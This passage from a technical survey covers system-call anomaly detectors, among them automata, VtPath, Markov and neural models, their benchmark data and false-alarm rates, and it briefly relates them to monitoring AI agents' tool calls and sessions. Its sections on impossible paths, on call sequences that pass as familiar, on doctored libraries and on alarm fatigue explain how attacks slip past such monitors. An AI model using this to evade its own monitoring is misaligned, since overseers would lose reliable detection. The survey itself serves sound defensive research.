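where α sets how strict the test is. It applies the test to every call and then to the states that follow. Say that 100 traces reach state 2 and 50 of them close the file there, while 24 of the 50 that reach state 4 close it. With α = 0.05 the right-hand side is about 0.33. The shares are 0.50 and 0.48, so the states pass. If 48 of the 50 had closed the file at state 4, the difference would be 0.46 and Alergia would keep the states apart.

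When only four traces reach a state, the bound against the same 100 traces rises to about 0.81, so almost any difference passes. Alergia therefore generalises most freely where it has the least data. This is useful when the goal is a compact model, but awkward for a security monitor, because many attacks take a program into rarely used code.

Windows compare the calls before a point in the trace, and k-tails compares the calls after it. The difference matters when an early call determines which calls may come much later. Suppose a program starts with either `open` or `socket`, then reads any number of times or not at all, and finishes with `close` if it started with `open` or `shutdown` if it started with `socket`. A trace that starts with `open` and finishes with `shutdown` is wrong, but if at least *k* − 1 reads lie between them, no window of length *k* contains both calls, and stide accepts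 the trace. An automaton can reject it after any number of reads and needs only two separate states for the reading phase, one for each kind of start. k-tails keeps those states separate even when its own *k* is 1, provided the training runs include one of each kind without reads, because `close` can follow one state and `shutdown` the other.

### Early automata for system calls

The first automata for system-call traces relied on human judgement or on windows of varying length. In 1997, Kosoresow and Hofmeyr grouped common runs of calls into "macros" and described normal behaviour as an automaton over these macros. They chose the macros by hand, and Ghosh and colleagues infer that they probably drew the automata by hand too. Marceau (2000) removed the need to pick one window length by building an automaton whose states stand for sequences of different lengths.

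Ghosh and colleagues automated the construction for events from the audit log of Solaris, a version of Unix. Their "state tester" reads the training data as a series of windows and assigns each window to a state. When a window is new to the automaton and the current state has no transition for its opening events, the learner adds a loop and assigns the window to the current state. New windows therefore tend to join existing states, which keeps the automaton small. In the 1999 intrusion detection evaluation that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency, the state tester detected all the attacks in which a local user gained administrator privileges, with about nine false alarms a day. These attacks were all buffer overruns, in which overlong input overwrites part of a program's memory. At the same false alarm rate, it detected about 35% of the attacks from remote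 machines. Many of these remote attacks, such as password guessing, did not misuse a program.

### Program locations as states

Sekar, Bendre, Dhurjati and Bollineni (2001), in *A Fast Automaton-Based Method for Detecting Anomalous Program Behaviors*, avoided the merging problem by also recording the program counter, the address of the instruction that a process is executing, at each system call. The monitor uses this address as the state, so two points in a trace are the same state if the program made both calls from the same place in its code. Because the program's structure determines the merges, the learner has no similarity rule to tune.

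Consider a small program with six system calls, numbered by location:

1. `open` the input.
2. `read` a record.
3. If the record is valid, `write` it to the output.
4. Otherwise, `lseek` to skip some data. After 3 or 4, go back to 2 if records remain.
5. `write` a total.
6. `close` the files.

The learner watches two runs, each with two records. In the first run the valid record comes first:

`open`/1, `read`/2, `write`/3, `read`/2, `lseek`/4, `write`/5, `close`/6

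In the second it comes last:

`open`/1, `read`/2, `lseek`/4, `read`/2, `write`/3, `write`/5, `close`/6

Each call adds a state for its location, if that state is new, and a transition from the location of the previous call.

| Location | Next locations after the first run | Added by the second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 3, 4 | – |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | – |

After two runs the automaton has all eight transitions that the program can make. It accepts any number of records, valid and invalid in any order, although those runs contained no more than two.

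With windows of six calls, stide learns much less from the same data. The program can produce 36 different windows of that length, and the two runs contain only four of them. If a third run processes three valid records, stide flags all four of its windows because none appeared in the first two runs. With windows of two calls, stide would learn as fast as the automaton, since the two runs contain all eight pairs of adjacent calls. But it would also accept `open, read, write, close`, in which the program skips writing its total. The automaton rejects that trace because the `write` at location 3 and the `write` at location 5 are different states, and only the second leads to `close`. It also raises an alarm if injected code makes an ordinary sequence of calls from an address where the program has never made a call.

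Real programs complicate this scheme because they usually make system calls through functions in shared libraries. The program counter then points into the library, which may load at a different address in each run. Sekar's monitor therefore reads the call stack, the area of memory where a process keeps a return address for every unfinished function. It follows these addresses back to the first one in the main program and uses that as the state, so all the system calls that a library function makes for one line of the program share a state, and the transitions between them loop back to it.

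The drawback is that the automaton contains little information about behaviour inside libraries. In *Anomaly Detection Using Call Stack Information* (2003), Feng, Kolesnikov and colleagues found that less than 1% of the web server httpd's system calls came from the main program itself. For more than 30%, the monitor had to go back at least three levels of function calls to find an address in the main program. An attacker who replaced a library with a doctored version could change a good deal of behaviour without creating a new state.

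### How it compared with windows

Sekar and his co-authors compared their automaton with window detectors on server programs and found it better in every respect they measured. It stopped growing after less training, raised fewer false positives and ran with less overhead. The worked example shows one reason for the faster learning. The automaton learns each step between two locations from a single occurrence, whereas a window detector needs an example of each combination of steps that fits in a window, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with window length.

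The profile took up a few kilobytes for a typical program, and checking a call took constant time. Feng and colleagues report an estimate that checking added only about 3% to running time. Intercepting the calls added between 100% and 250%, because the prototype did this outside the kernel, and a window detector would have had the same overhead. Feng and colleagues expected a monitor inside the kernel to add far less overhead.

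Feng and colleagues later ran the original software and found bugs that raised its false positive rate and slowed its learning, so they wrote a corrected version. On the file-transfer server ftpd, the corrected automaton stopped growing after about five million system calls. They tested it on normal traces with a slightly different mix of activity, to allow for changes between training and use. Profiles trained on more than a million calls produced no false positives, counted as mismatched states or transitions per system call. Scripts imitating common user activities generated all of this traffic, so the method probably did better than it would on a server that real people use. The rerun did not include windows, so the claim that the automaton is better than them rests on the original comparison.

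A log of an agent's tool calls also contains nothing equivalent to program locations, so the states of an automaton built from agent traces have to come from the calls themselves. A later section covers these automata.

### Automata derived from code

A learned automaton lacks any transition that the training runs missed, so it can raise false alarms on normal behavior. Wagner and Dean (2001), in *Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis*, removed this source of false alarms by deriving the automaton from the source code through static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Their call-graph model follows every branch in the code and records which system calls can come next. The automaton is nondeterministic, meaning that one call may lead to several possible states, because the analysis cannot predict which branch a run will take. The monitor tracks all the possible states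 and raises an alarm only when none is left.

If the analysis is correct, no legitimate run can set off an alarm, however unusual it is. Ben-Cohen and Wool (2008) built a Linux detector on the same principle and put "Zero False-Alarm" in the title of their paper, *Korset*. Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *Gray-Box Extraction of Execution Graphs for Anomaly Detection*, list conditions where the analysis is unavailable or fails: the source code may be missing, programs compiled for the common x86 processors are hard to analyse, some vendors deliberately scramble their code, and some programs modify themselves. Wagner and Dean also had to make their model looser than the actual program because of function pointers, which let a program choose a function while it runs.

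A model derived from code also accepts every path the code allows, including paths that a particular site never uses. A model built from sendmail's code would presumably accept the *sunsendmailcp* attack, because sendmail ran as programmed, but the profile learned from normal mail handling flagged it. Wagner and Dean's code-derived model detects when a program stops running its own code as written, and its alarms nearly always indicate attacks. A learned profile detects departures from the program's usual behavior, which can include misuse of features that work as designed.

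### Impossible paths

Sekar's automaton and the call-graph model both accept some paths that no correct run can take. A function should return to the place that called it, but when two places call the same function, a finite automaton uses the same states for both calls. It therefore accepts a path that enters the function from one place and returns to the other. Wagner and Dean named these "impossible paths".

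Feng and colleagues wrote a program to show how an attacker could use one. It handles a login, and its structure is as follows:

- If the user is an ordinary user, call `read_next_cmd` from place I, carry out an unprivileged command and stop.
- Otherwise, call `read_next_cmd` from place II, take on administrator powers with `seteuid` and carry out a privileged command.

The function `read_next_cmd` makes the system call `umask`, copies the user's command into a buffer that is too small, and then calls `write`. An ordinary user supplies an overlong command, which overwrites the return address on the stack, so the function returns to place II even though it was called from place I. The program then gives itself administrator powers and, in the example, sends the password file to the attacker.

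The system calls are `umask, write, seteuid`, the same as for a real administrator, so every window is familiar. Every program location is also valid, because `umask` leads to `write` in both cases and `seteuid` legitimately follows `write` when the function returns to place II.

Wagner and Dean had proposed the abstract stack model to rule out impossible paths. It is a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack. When the model enters a function, it puts the return location on the stack, and it must go back to that location when it leaves. A finite automaton can't match calls with returns this way if functions can call themselves to any depth. *A Formal Framework for Program Anomaly Detection*, by Shu, Yao and Ryder, therefore ranks pushdown models above windows and finite automata, which it puts on the same level.

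Even so, the abstract stack model misses the login attack, because the monitor observes only the system calls and must infer the stack from them. Nothing before `umask` distinguishes place I from place II, so the whole trace is consistent with the program having called the function from place II. A pushdown model can exclude an impossible path only if no possible path produces the same system calls. Feng and colleagues also report that Wagner and Dean's monitors were too slow for many programs, adding more than 40 minutes per transaction for half of the programs they tested, because the monitor had to follow so many possible stacks.

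Later work tried to make pushdown models faster. *Efficient context-sensitive intrusion detection* presents the Dyck model, which is also derived from the program but records the stack changes at function calls as they happen. It was ten times more precise than a finite automaton without this information and, with a technique that limits the number of recorded events, took similar time to run. *Formalizing Sensitivity in Static Analysis for Intrusion Detection* describes other ways to remove the nondeterminism that made pushdown models slow.

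### Reading the real stack

VtPath, built by Feng and colleagues, learns from normal runs as Sekar's automaton does, but it reads the whole call stack at each system call. It lists the return addresses in order, starting from the main function, followed by the program counter. It then compares this list with the one from the previous system call and finds the first position at which they differ. From that position it derives a virtual path, which records the functions the program must have left and entered between the two calls. During training, VtPath stores all the return addresses it sees in one table and all the virtual paths in another.

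In a normal login, the lists for `umask` and `write` both contain place I, and they differ only in the last entry. The virtual path is a single step within `read_next_cmd`. In the attack, the overflow has already changed the return address when the program reaches `write`. The list for `umask` contains place I and the list for `write` contains place II, so the virtual path is:

leave `read_next_cmd`; go from place I to place II; enter `read_next_cmd`

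No normal run does this between `umask` and `write`, and VtPath raises an alarm before the program reaches `seteuid`.

A second test program used the same function to check a user name and then a password, with a parameter selecting the check. The attack overwrote the parameter so that the program checked the user name twice. VtPath caught this as well, because the program left the user-name branch and returned to the place where it had called the function for the password check. The window method, Sekar's automaton and both of Wagner and Dean's models missed both attacks. Feng and colleagues worked out the results for Wagner and Dean's models by hand because they did not have the software.

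These attacks show that the weakness is real, but not how common it is. Feng and colleagues wrote both vulnerable programs. An attacker would need to find code with a suitable structure or, as Feng and colleagues suggest, add it to an open-source project disguised as a bug fix. VtPath and Sekar's automaton both detected three published exploits, which targeted efstool, dhcpd and gdm.

More detail in each state should slow learning and cause more false alarms. Gao and colleagues describe window detectors, Sekar's automaton and VtPath as one kind of automaton with different input symbols. Window detectors use the system call alone, Sekar's automaton adds the program counter, and VtPath also adds the return addresses. For the same memory of past calls, more detailed symbols can only reduce the set of traces that the automaton accepts.

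Feng and colleagues found almost the same false positive rates for VtPath and their corrected version of Sekar's automaton, and VtPath's profile of ftpd levelled off at fewer entries. They suggest this is because of how the two methods handle libraries. Sekar's monitor traces a library's calls back to the main program, so it has to relearn the same step inside the library for every place that uses the library, while VtPath learns the step once. VtPath also treats signal handlers, which can interrupt a program at any point, as separate short runs, so an interruption in a new place does not look like a new path. VtPath's ftpd profile was still about three times larger on disk, at 30 kilobytes against 10.

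Reading the stack slows a program moderately. When Gao and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel, extracting return addresses raised the time from 80.2 to 84.9 seconds, or 5.9%. Shu and colleagues cite a finding that industry tolerates a slowdown of at most about 5% from a security measure, and they note that no commercial product had gone beyond modeling plain system-call sequences.

### How far an execution graph generalises

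VtPath stores each virtual path as a unit, so it flags a new combination of steps even when it has seen every step separately. The execution graphs of Gao and colleagues use the same stack information but combine the steps. Their example program calls a function `f`, then a function `g`, then `f` again. Function `f` always makes system call 5 and then, depending on its parameter, either call 3 or call 4. In training, the first use of `f` always leads to call 3 and the second always to call 4:

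`5, 3, 2, 5, 4`

The graph has a node for each return address and each system call, and three kinds of edge: from a place that calls a function to a place inside it, from one place to a later place within the same function, and from a function back to its caller. The learner first adds the edges it can read off each pair of consecutive system calls, then adds the edges that the existing ones imply. Both places in the main program enter `f` at the same point, and from that point the program can reach call 4 and return. So call 4 must also be able to return to the first place, even though no training run did this. The graph therefore accepts `5, 4, 2, 5, 3`. VtPath would flag this sequence because no training run contained the whole path from call 4 through the first place into `g`.

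Gao and colleagues proved two theorems comparing what the graph accepts with the program's control flow graph, a map of every order in which the code allows function calls and system calls to occur. The theorems assume that nothing tampered with the return addresses during training.

1. Everything that the execution graph accepts is also possible according to the program's control flow graph. Impossible paths are therefore excluded, without any analysis of the code.
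2. For any set of training runs, there is some program that could have produced them and whose control flow graph allows exactly what the execution graph accepts.

Together, these two theorems determine how far to generalise. The learner cannot determine which program produced the training runs, because many different programs could have. The first theorem shows that each of these programs allows everything in the execution graph, and the second shows that at least one of them allows nothing more. The graph therefore accepts exactly the traces that every candidate program would allow. A larger set would admit an intrusion for at least one candidate, and a smaller one would raise alarms on behaviour that the training runs already show to be possible.

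This does not contradict Gold's result, because the learner has more than a list of calls. It also has return addresses, which show where functions begin and end, and it assumes that functions return to their callers. The graph still does not identify the program, because it lacks any branch that training never exercised. The control flow graph also ignores the values of variables, so it can accept sequences that the program cannot produce. If the example program always passes the same two parameters to `f`, it can never produce `5, 4, 2, 5, 3`, but the graph accepts that sequence.

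The paper on execution graphs measured speed but not false alarms or attack detection. On four file-transfer and web servers, checking each system call took between 0.13 and 1.06 microseconds, not counting the time needed to read the stack.

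## Do probabilities and neural networks beat stored sequences?

Stored windows and the automata built from them accept or reject each call depending on whether the training data contained that step. They can therefore miss an attack made up of steps that are in the training data but very rare. A probability-based detector can flag rare steps, which is why one caught the sequences that stide's short windows missed in Tan and Maxion's artificial data. But much legitimate behaviour is rare too, so probabilities help only if rare steps come from attacks more often than from unusual normal work.

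### Scoring a trace by its surprise

A Markov chain is a finite automaton with a probability on each transition. In the simplest version, the state is the latest call, and the learner estimates each probability by counting. If `open` occurs 1,000 times in training and `read` follows it 990 times, then *p*(`read` | `open`) = 0.99. The probability of a whole trace is the product of its steps:

*P*(*x*) = *p*(*x*₁) · *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) · … · *p*(*x*_L | *x*_{L−1})

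This product shrinks as the trace gets longer, so detectors often use the average negative log-likelihood instead:

*S*(*x*) = −(1/*L*) · log₂ *P*(*x*)

A call with probability *p* contributes −log₂ *p* bits of surprise. A call that was certain to occur contributes 0 bits, one with probability 1/2 1 bit, and one with probability 1/100 about 6.6 bits.

Suppose that 1,000 training traces all begin with their only `open`. The next call is `read` in 990 of them and `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions, in the other ten. After `chmod` the program always reads, and after `read` it is equally likely to read again or to close the file. Two traces of four calls then score as follows:

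| Trace | Probability of each call | Surprise in bits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open, read, read, close` | 1, 0.99, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.01, 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| `open, chmod, read, close` | 1, 0.01, 1, 0.5 | 0, 6.64, 0, 1 | 1.91 |

Stide with a window of two accepts both traces because every pair of consecutive calls in them occurred in training. A detector with a threshold of one bit per call flags the second trace.

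A step that never occurred has an estimated probability of zero and infinite surprise. To avoid this, the learner can add a small count to every possible call. Adding one to each of the four calls here gives the new step from `open` to `close` a surprise of about 10 bits. The new step from `chmod` to `close` gets only 3.8 bits, because the training data contain just ten examples of what follows `chmod`. That is less than the 6.5 bits for the familiar step from `open` to `chmod`. Stide, by contrast, would flag the step from `chmod` to `close` and accept the one from `open` to `chmod`. Smoothing can therefore hide new behaviour in rarely used code, where many attacks take place.

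Averaging can also hide an attack. In a trace of 1,000 calls, the `chmod` step would add less than 0.007 bits to the average, so a detector for long traces needs to score single calls or short sequences.

### The 1999 comparison

Warrender and colleagues tested whether more powerful models would do better than stide. Most of their normal data came from everyday use, and they made the traces public.

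| Program | Intrusion | Intrusion traces | Normal traces | Normal calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lpr (MIT) | *lprcp* | 1,001 | 2,703 | 2.9 million |
| lpr (New Mexico) | *lprcp* | 1,001 | 4,298 | 2.0 million |
| named | buffer overrun | 2 | 27 | 9.2 million |
| xlock | buffer overrun | 2 | 72 | 16.9 million |
| login | program with a hidden back door | 9 | 12 | 8,894 |
| ps | program with a hidden back door | 26 | 24 | 6,144 |
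| inetd | denial of service | 31 | 3 | 541 |
| stide | denial of service | 105 | 13,726 | 15.6 million |
| sendmail | none | – | 71,760 | 44.5 million |

The program stide appears in the table because the researchers attacked it while it was analysing the sendmail data. No known attack worked on their version of sendmail, so they used sendmail only to measure false positives.

They compared four methods:

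- Stide counted how many of the last 20 windows were unfamiliar.
- T-stide, or stide with a frequency threshold, also counted a stored window as a mismatch if it made up less than 0.001% of the training data. For sendmail, a window that had occurred 20 times was still too rare.
- RIPPER, a program that learns rules from examples, predicted the last call in a window from the calls before it. A window was a mismatch if it broke a rule that had proved reliable in training. Lee, Stolfo and Chan had already applied rule learning to sendmail traces in *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection* (1997).
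- A hidden Markov model has states that do not correspond to particular calls. Each state has one set of probabilities for the next state and another for the call it produces. The detector followed every path through the model that could produce the trace, and flagged a call if all of them required a transition or an output below a threshold probability.

An intrusion counted as detected if the signal passed the threshold anywhere in its traces. The false positive rate was the share of decisions that flagged normal data. Each decision covered a window in the first three methods and a single call in the hidden Markov model.

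Stide, t-stide and the hidden Markov model all reached an average detection rate of 96.9% and missed two of the login traces. RIPPER reached 95.3% and missed three. The login test was strict because it included sessions in which nobody used the back door, so the foreign code never ran.

False positive rates differed by several orders of magnitude between programs. Sendmail and the New Mexico lpr data had the highest rates, even though the researchers had matched the amount of training data to each program's variety. T-stide was consistently worse than the other three methods, none of which was best on every program. It did worse because programs repeat themselves. For example, the long xlock trace consists mostly of the same five calls, so every other normal window looks rare by comparison.

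The hidden Markov model had the best average accuracy, partly because it generalises over repetition. If the training data shows a call once, three times and four times in a row, the model will probably accept two in a row, whereas stide flags at least one window. In these data, such flags were always false alarms. The scoring also favoured the model, because one misplaced call produced several mismatches for the window methods but only one for the model.

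The model that achieved this accuracy took about two months to train on the largest data set, while each of the other methods took a few hours. The time for each pass through the data grows with the square of the number of states, and the researchers used about as many states as the program had distinct calls. A typical model with 40 states and 40 calls has about 3,200 probabilities to estimate. For lpr, the model also used most of its states to represent how often the program alternated between `read` and `write`, until the researchers built that loop in by hand.

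Warrender and colleagues concluded that system-call data are regular enough for simple models to work well, and that choosing what to record matters more than choosing how to model it. Their results support the first conclusion, but with some caution, because they picked the thresholds using the same intrusions that they reported and gave no error estimates. The second conclusion goes beyond the experiment, because they tested all four methods only on sequences of system calls. Their results did vary more between programs than between methods.

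### Windows that depend on context

A fixed window is too short at some points in a program and too long at others. Eskin, Lee and Stolfo, in *Modeling System Calls for Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Window Sizes*, let the number of preceding calls depend on the calls themselves. They also let the model ignore some positions. For instance, a program might have two possible paths:

`ioctl, mmap, open, mmap, unlink`

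`ioctl, mmap, close, mmap, unlink`

A model that predicts `unlink` from all four earlier calls splits its evidence between two contexts that differ only in the third position. If it ignores that position, it combines the evidence from both contexts into one estimate.

The learner arranges these choices in a tree. It follows the preceding calls from the root, skips the positions the tree ignores, and reaches a leaf with the probabilities for the next call. Since nobody knows the best tree in advance, the method takes a weighted average over an exponentially large set of trees. The computation stays manageable because the trees share parts. After each training example, the method multiplies each tree's weight by the probability that tree gave to the call that occurred. If two trees start with equal weights and give that call probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the ratio of their weights becomes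 2 to 1 after one example and 1,024 to 1 after ten such examples.

Eskin and colleagues also used conditional entropy to choose the best fixed window size. They trained on one part of the data and measured entropy on another. This kept long sequences that occur only once from artificially lowering the entropy, as had happened in Tan and Maxion's random data. For most programs, the entropy fell to a minimum and then rose as the window grew, and the fixed window at the minimum generally detected intrusions best.

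On seven sets of traces from New Mexico and Lincoln Laboratory, the context-dependent model generally did better than stide and t-stide. Flexible windows accounted for only part of the gain, since a threshold on probability worked better than counting mismatches even with fixed windows of the same length.

The evidence is thin, however. One of the seven programs, `eject`, had six intrusion traces and seven normal traces with 1,278 calls in total. A single false positive among those calls gives a rate of at least 0.078%, but the published curves stop at 0.05%, so for `eject` they show only how many intrusions each method detected before its first false alarm. The ftpd data contained one intrusion trace, so a method's detection rate there could only be 0% or 100%.

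### Recurrent networks as language models

A Markov chain needs a separate estimate for every context, and the number of contexts grows quickly with their length. A recurrent neural network instead keeps a list of numbers as its internal state, updates it after each call, and uses it to compute a probability for every possible next call. *LSTM-Based System-Call Language Modeling and Robust Ensemble Method* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2016) treats system calls as words and traces as sentences. It uses long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design with a memory cell that makes it easier to learn connections between distant calls.

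The detection score is still average surprise, and training adjusts the network to reduce the surprise of normal traces. Low surprise in training does not guarantee few false alarms on new traces, so Kim and colleagues trained three networks of different sizes and combined their scores. From each network's score for a trace, they subtracted that network's median score on normal training traces. They kept positive results, divided negative ones by 1,000, and averaged the three values. A trace that scored low on all three networks therefore ended up close to zero, which was meant to reduce false alarms.

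*Using a Neural Network to Detect Anomalies given an N-gram Profile* (2021) adds an LSTM to a profile of stored windows. The LSTM filters the profile's output to reduce repeated false alarms caused by recurring patterns of matches and mismatches.

According to *Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces* (2023), LSTM language models, which are recurrent networks, cannot capture dependencies that span more than 200 to 400 symbols. By then, the Transformer, a network that relates all positions in a sequence to one another directly, had mostly replaced LSTMs in language modelling. However, the computation it needs grows with the square of the sequence length, which is a serious problem when a process can make millions of calls.

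### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies compare neural models with one another more often than with stored sequences. *LIGHT-HIDS* (Gungor, Kale and colleagues, 2025) used two parts of the Leipzig Intrusion Detection Data Set (LID-DS). One contains brute-force password guessing, and the other SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a program's input. The training and validation sets held only normal sequences, while the test set also included attacks.

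Their system compresses each sequence into a short vector with a small neural network, then runs a standard outlier detector on the vectors. They compared it with an LSTM, two other neural models that predict the next call, and older outlier detectors. The F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with the detection rate, and its maximum is 1.

| Model | F1, password guessing | F1, SQL injection |
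|---|---|---|
| LIGHT-HIDS | 0.973 | 0.766 |
| Best neural model that predicts the next call | 0.958 | 0.735 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.955 | 0.732 |

The one-class support vector machine, a method that draws a boundary around normal examples, was almost as good as the best next-call model. It used LSTM features averaged over the whole sequence, which removes most of the information about order. LIGHT-HIDS was up to 75 times faster than the strongest baselines, a clearer advantage than its small lead in accuracy. Gungor and colleagues did not include stide, so we can't tell from their results whether any of these models beats stored windows.

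An F1 score also does not determine the false positive rate. Gungor and colleagues set the alarm threshold at two standard deviations above the mean score of normal validation sequences. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, as they assumed, this threshold flags about 2.3% of normal sequences.

Tao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework*, report false positive rates on a new Linux data set with 1,309 benign samples and 329 malicious ones. Their rates for simple classifiers rise in steps of about 1/393, which implies that the test set held roughly 390 benign samples, or 30% of the benign total. All five full detection systems they compared learned from labelled attacks as well as normal runs. The systems flagged 0.34% to 3.31% of benign samples and detected 86% to 99.5% of malicious ones. Tao and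 colleagues' own system flagged 0.46% and detected 99.2%. These figures do not show how well a detector trained only on normal data would do, or how these systems would handle a kind of attack missing from training.

Tao and colleagues also gave windows of different lengths to four standard classifiers. A window of one call contains no information about order.

| Classifier | Single calls: F1 | False positives | Windows of four: F1 | False positives | Windows of seven: F1 | False positives |
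|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.894 | 2.8% | 0.585 | 24.9% | 0.409 | 64.4% |
| XGBoost | 0.925 | 1.8% | 0.841 | 2.3% | 0.731 | 4.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.909 | 2.3% | 0.295 | 23.4% | 0.207 | 13.7% |
| Decision tree | 0.876 | 2.8% | 0.772 | 5.1% | 0.732 | 5.9% |

All four classifiers did best with single calls, but order may still be useful. Windows of seven calls produced about 297,000 features for only 1,638 samples, too many to learn from reliably. The traces also mixed calls from several processes and threads in time order, so many windows arose by chance from the order in which the kernel's scheduler ran them. Forrest and colleagues had avoided part of this problem by recording each process separately, but calls from threads within one process can still interleave.

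When Tao and colleagues regrouped the calls by the file, socket or other resource they used, the nearest-neighbour score for windows of four rose from 0.295 to 0.769. The other three classifiers gained only 0.01 to 0.09. Replacing nearest neighbours with XGBoost on the original windows raised the score more, from 0.295 to 0.841, so this experiment does not show that the choice of data matters more than the choice of model. The best regrouped windows of any length scored 0.924, no better than single calls in their original order.

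Other recent detectors build a provenance graph, which links processes, files and network connections by the operations between them. *Host Behavioral Consistency Modeling for Causal and Interpretable Intrusion Detection* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of surprise to such a graph. Its neural network predicts the type of system call between two items, such as a shell and a password file, from the recent history of both. A poor prediction raises the anomaly score. The alarm threshold is the highest score in a reserved set of benign data, so tuning it doesn't require known attacks.

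They report results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. It remains informative when attacks are very rare. On CADETS, one of three data sets they used from DARPA's Transparent Computing programme, their method scored 0.40 higher than the best alternative. The gain may come from the graph as much as from the network, because the model's input includes the process and file involved in each call.

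Rare but normal activity still causes false positives in these systems, as it did in t-stide in 1999. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) describes tests on an industrial host where unknown processes appeared every day. The researchers trained provenance detectors on one day of data and tested them on the following week. For two of the detectors, Magic and Flash, about half of the false positives came from activities that appeared only rarely in the training data.

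General-purpose language models have not solved the problem either. *HIDBench* (2026) tested them as host intrusion detectors, and their average Matthews coefficient was 0.458 on the HW17 data set and 0.570 on HW20. On WIN10, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly flagged 1.407% of benign events, or about 14,000 in every million. All the models did substantially worse on DARPA's E5 data than on its earlier E3 data, partly because several attacks in E5 overlapped in time.

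### The traces behind the results

Public data sets have shaped this research, since a new method is much easier to test on existing traces than on a working computer. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues link the "flurry" of work on system calls to the release of labelled data sets. Three of these have been used especially often.

| Data set | Contents | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico | Traces of individual Unix programs from the 1990s, some from daily use | Old systems, very few distinct attacks per program |
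| ADFA-LD | 833 normal training traces, 4,372 normal validation traces and 746 attack traces of six types, from Ubuntu 11.04 around 2012 | System-call names only, no arguments |
| LID-DS | Labelled normal and attack sequences in separate attack scenarios, with a 2019 version still in use | Results depend heavily on the scenario |

A large number of traces can make a data set look more varied than it is. Kim and colleagues list 2,002 attack traces for lpr, all of one type, from two runs of *lprcp* that each submitted 1,001 print jobs. Warrender and colleagues counted a run as detected if any of its jobs raised an alarm. Counting every job separately can produce a detection rate that looks precise but covers only one attack tried at two sites.

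ADFA-LD has more types of attack, but its training set is less than a fifth the size of its normal validation set. This probably puts stored windows at a disadvantage, because any legitimate sequence missing from the 833 training traces counts as a mismatch, while a model that generalizes more may accept it. A neural model could therefore beat stide on ADFA-LD partly because the training coverage is low, and lose some of that lead on a server with months of normal traces. ADFA-LD also omits system-call arguments, so it can't be used to test methods that rely on file names or network addresses.

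Old traces can still show whether one algorithm handles a given sequence better than another, but they are little help in estimating false alarm rates on current systems. A web service running in containers produces different calls from SunOS printing a document, and attackers now use different techniques. In *NLP Methods in Host-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), Sworna, Mousavi and Babar reviewed work from 2010 to 2022 and found 20 data sets. They describe the most widely used public ones as usually outdated and lacking varied attacks, and they advise developers to train and validate on their own organisation's data. Newer collections exist, but *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers had rarely used two of them, ATLASv2 and the simulated data from the NodLink project. LID-DS remains a benchmark in studies such as *A Multi-Layer Cloud-IDS Pipeline with LLM and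 Adaptive Q-Learning Calibration* (2026).

Even a newer data set can give a misleading ranking if it covers only a few attacks. Password guessing, for example, produces a distinctive pattern of calls because it causes many failed logins. In the LID-DS results of Gungor and colleagues, the one-class support vector machine's F1 score was 0.22 lower on SQL injection than on password guessing, while the three best baselines on each attack were within 0.02 of one another. Among the good models, the choice of test attack therefore affected the score about ten times as much as the choice of model, although some weaker models trailed by much more.

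## Why do false alarms decide whether the method is usable?

Attack traces make up a large share of most test sets but are extremely rare on a working system. A detector can therefore do well on a benchmark and still raise almost nothing but false alarms in daily use.

### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, analysed this problem with Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of an alarm given an attack to the probability of an attack given an alarm. Let *I* mean that a session contains an intrusion and *A* that the detector raises an alarm. Then

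*P*(*I* | *A*) = *P*(*I*) · *P*(*A* | *I*) / [*P*(*I*) · *P*(*A* | *I*) + *P*(not *I*) · *P*(*A* | not *I*)]

Here *P*(*A* | *I*) is the detection rate and *P*(*A* | not *I*) is the false positive rate per session.

Suppose that an organisation runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and one of them is an attack. Its detector catches every attack and flags 1% of benign sessions. About 100 false alarms (9,999 × 0.01) then accompany the one true alarm, and

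*P*(*I* | *A*) = 0.0001 × 1 / (0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0099

Just under 1% of alarms are real. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare attacks are, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. The same calculation with other error rates gives the following results:

| False positive rate per session | False alarms a day | Real alarms, if detection is 100% | Real alarms, if detection is 70% |
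|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 91% | 88% |

In this table, raising detection from 70% to 100% adds at most nine percentage points to the share of real alarms. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% adds about 41 points when detection is 100%. Axelsson therefore calls the false alarm rate the limiting factor. The absence of an alarm also provides little information, since a detector that never raised one would classify 9,999 of the 10,000 sessions correctly.

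Axelsson considered a site with a few tens of Unix workstations that produced 100,000 events a day, each made up of ten audit records. He assumed two intrusions a day, affecting one event each. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it could flag only one benign event in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged one in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson had no measured attack frequencies, and if attacks are rarer than he assumed, the false-alarm rate must be even lower.

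Axelsson also found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms. Based on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, he thought most people would lose faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. Attackers can exploit this. He cites a 1948 observation that the best time for an intruder to tackle an alarm system is while the building is in normal use, because the guards are then used to false alarms.

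### From calls to sessions

A detector that checks every call has many chances to be wrong in each session. If it wrongly flags each call with independent probability *q*, it flags a benign trace of *n* calls with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

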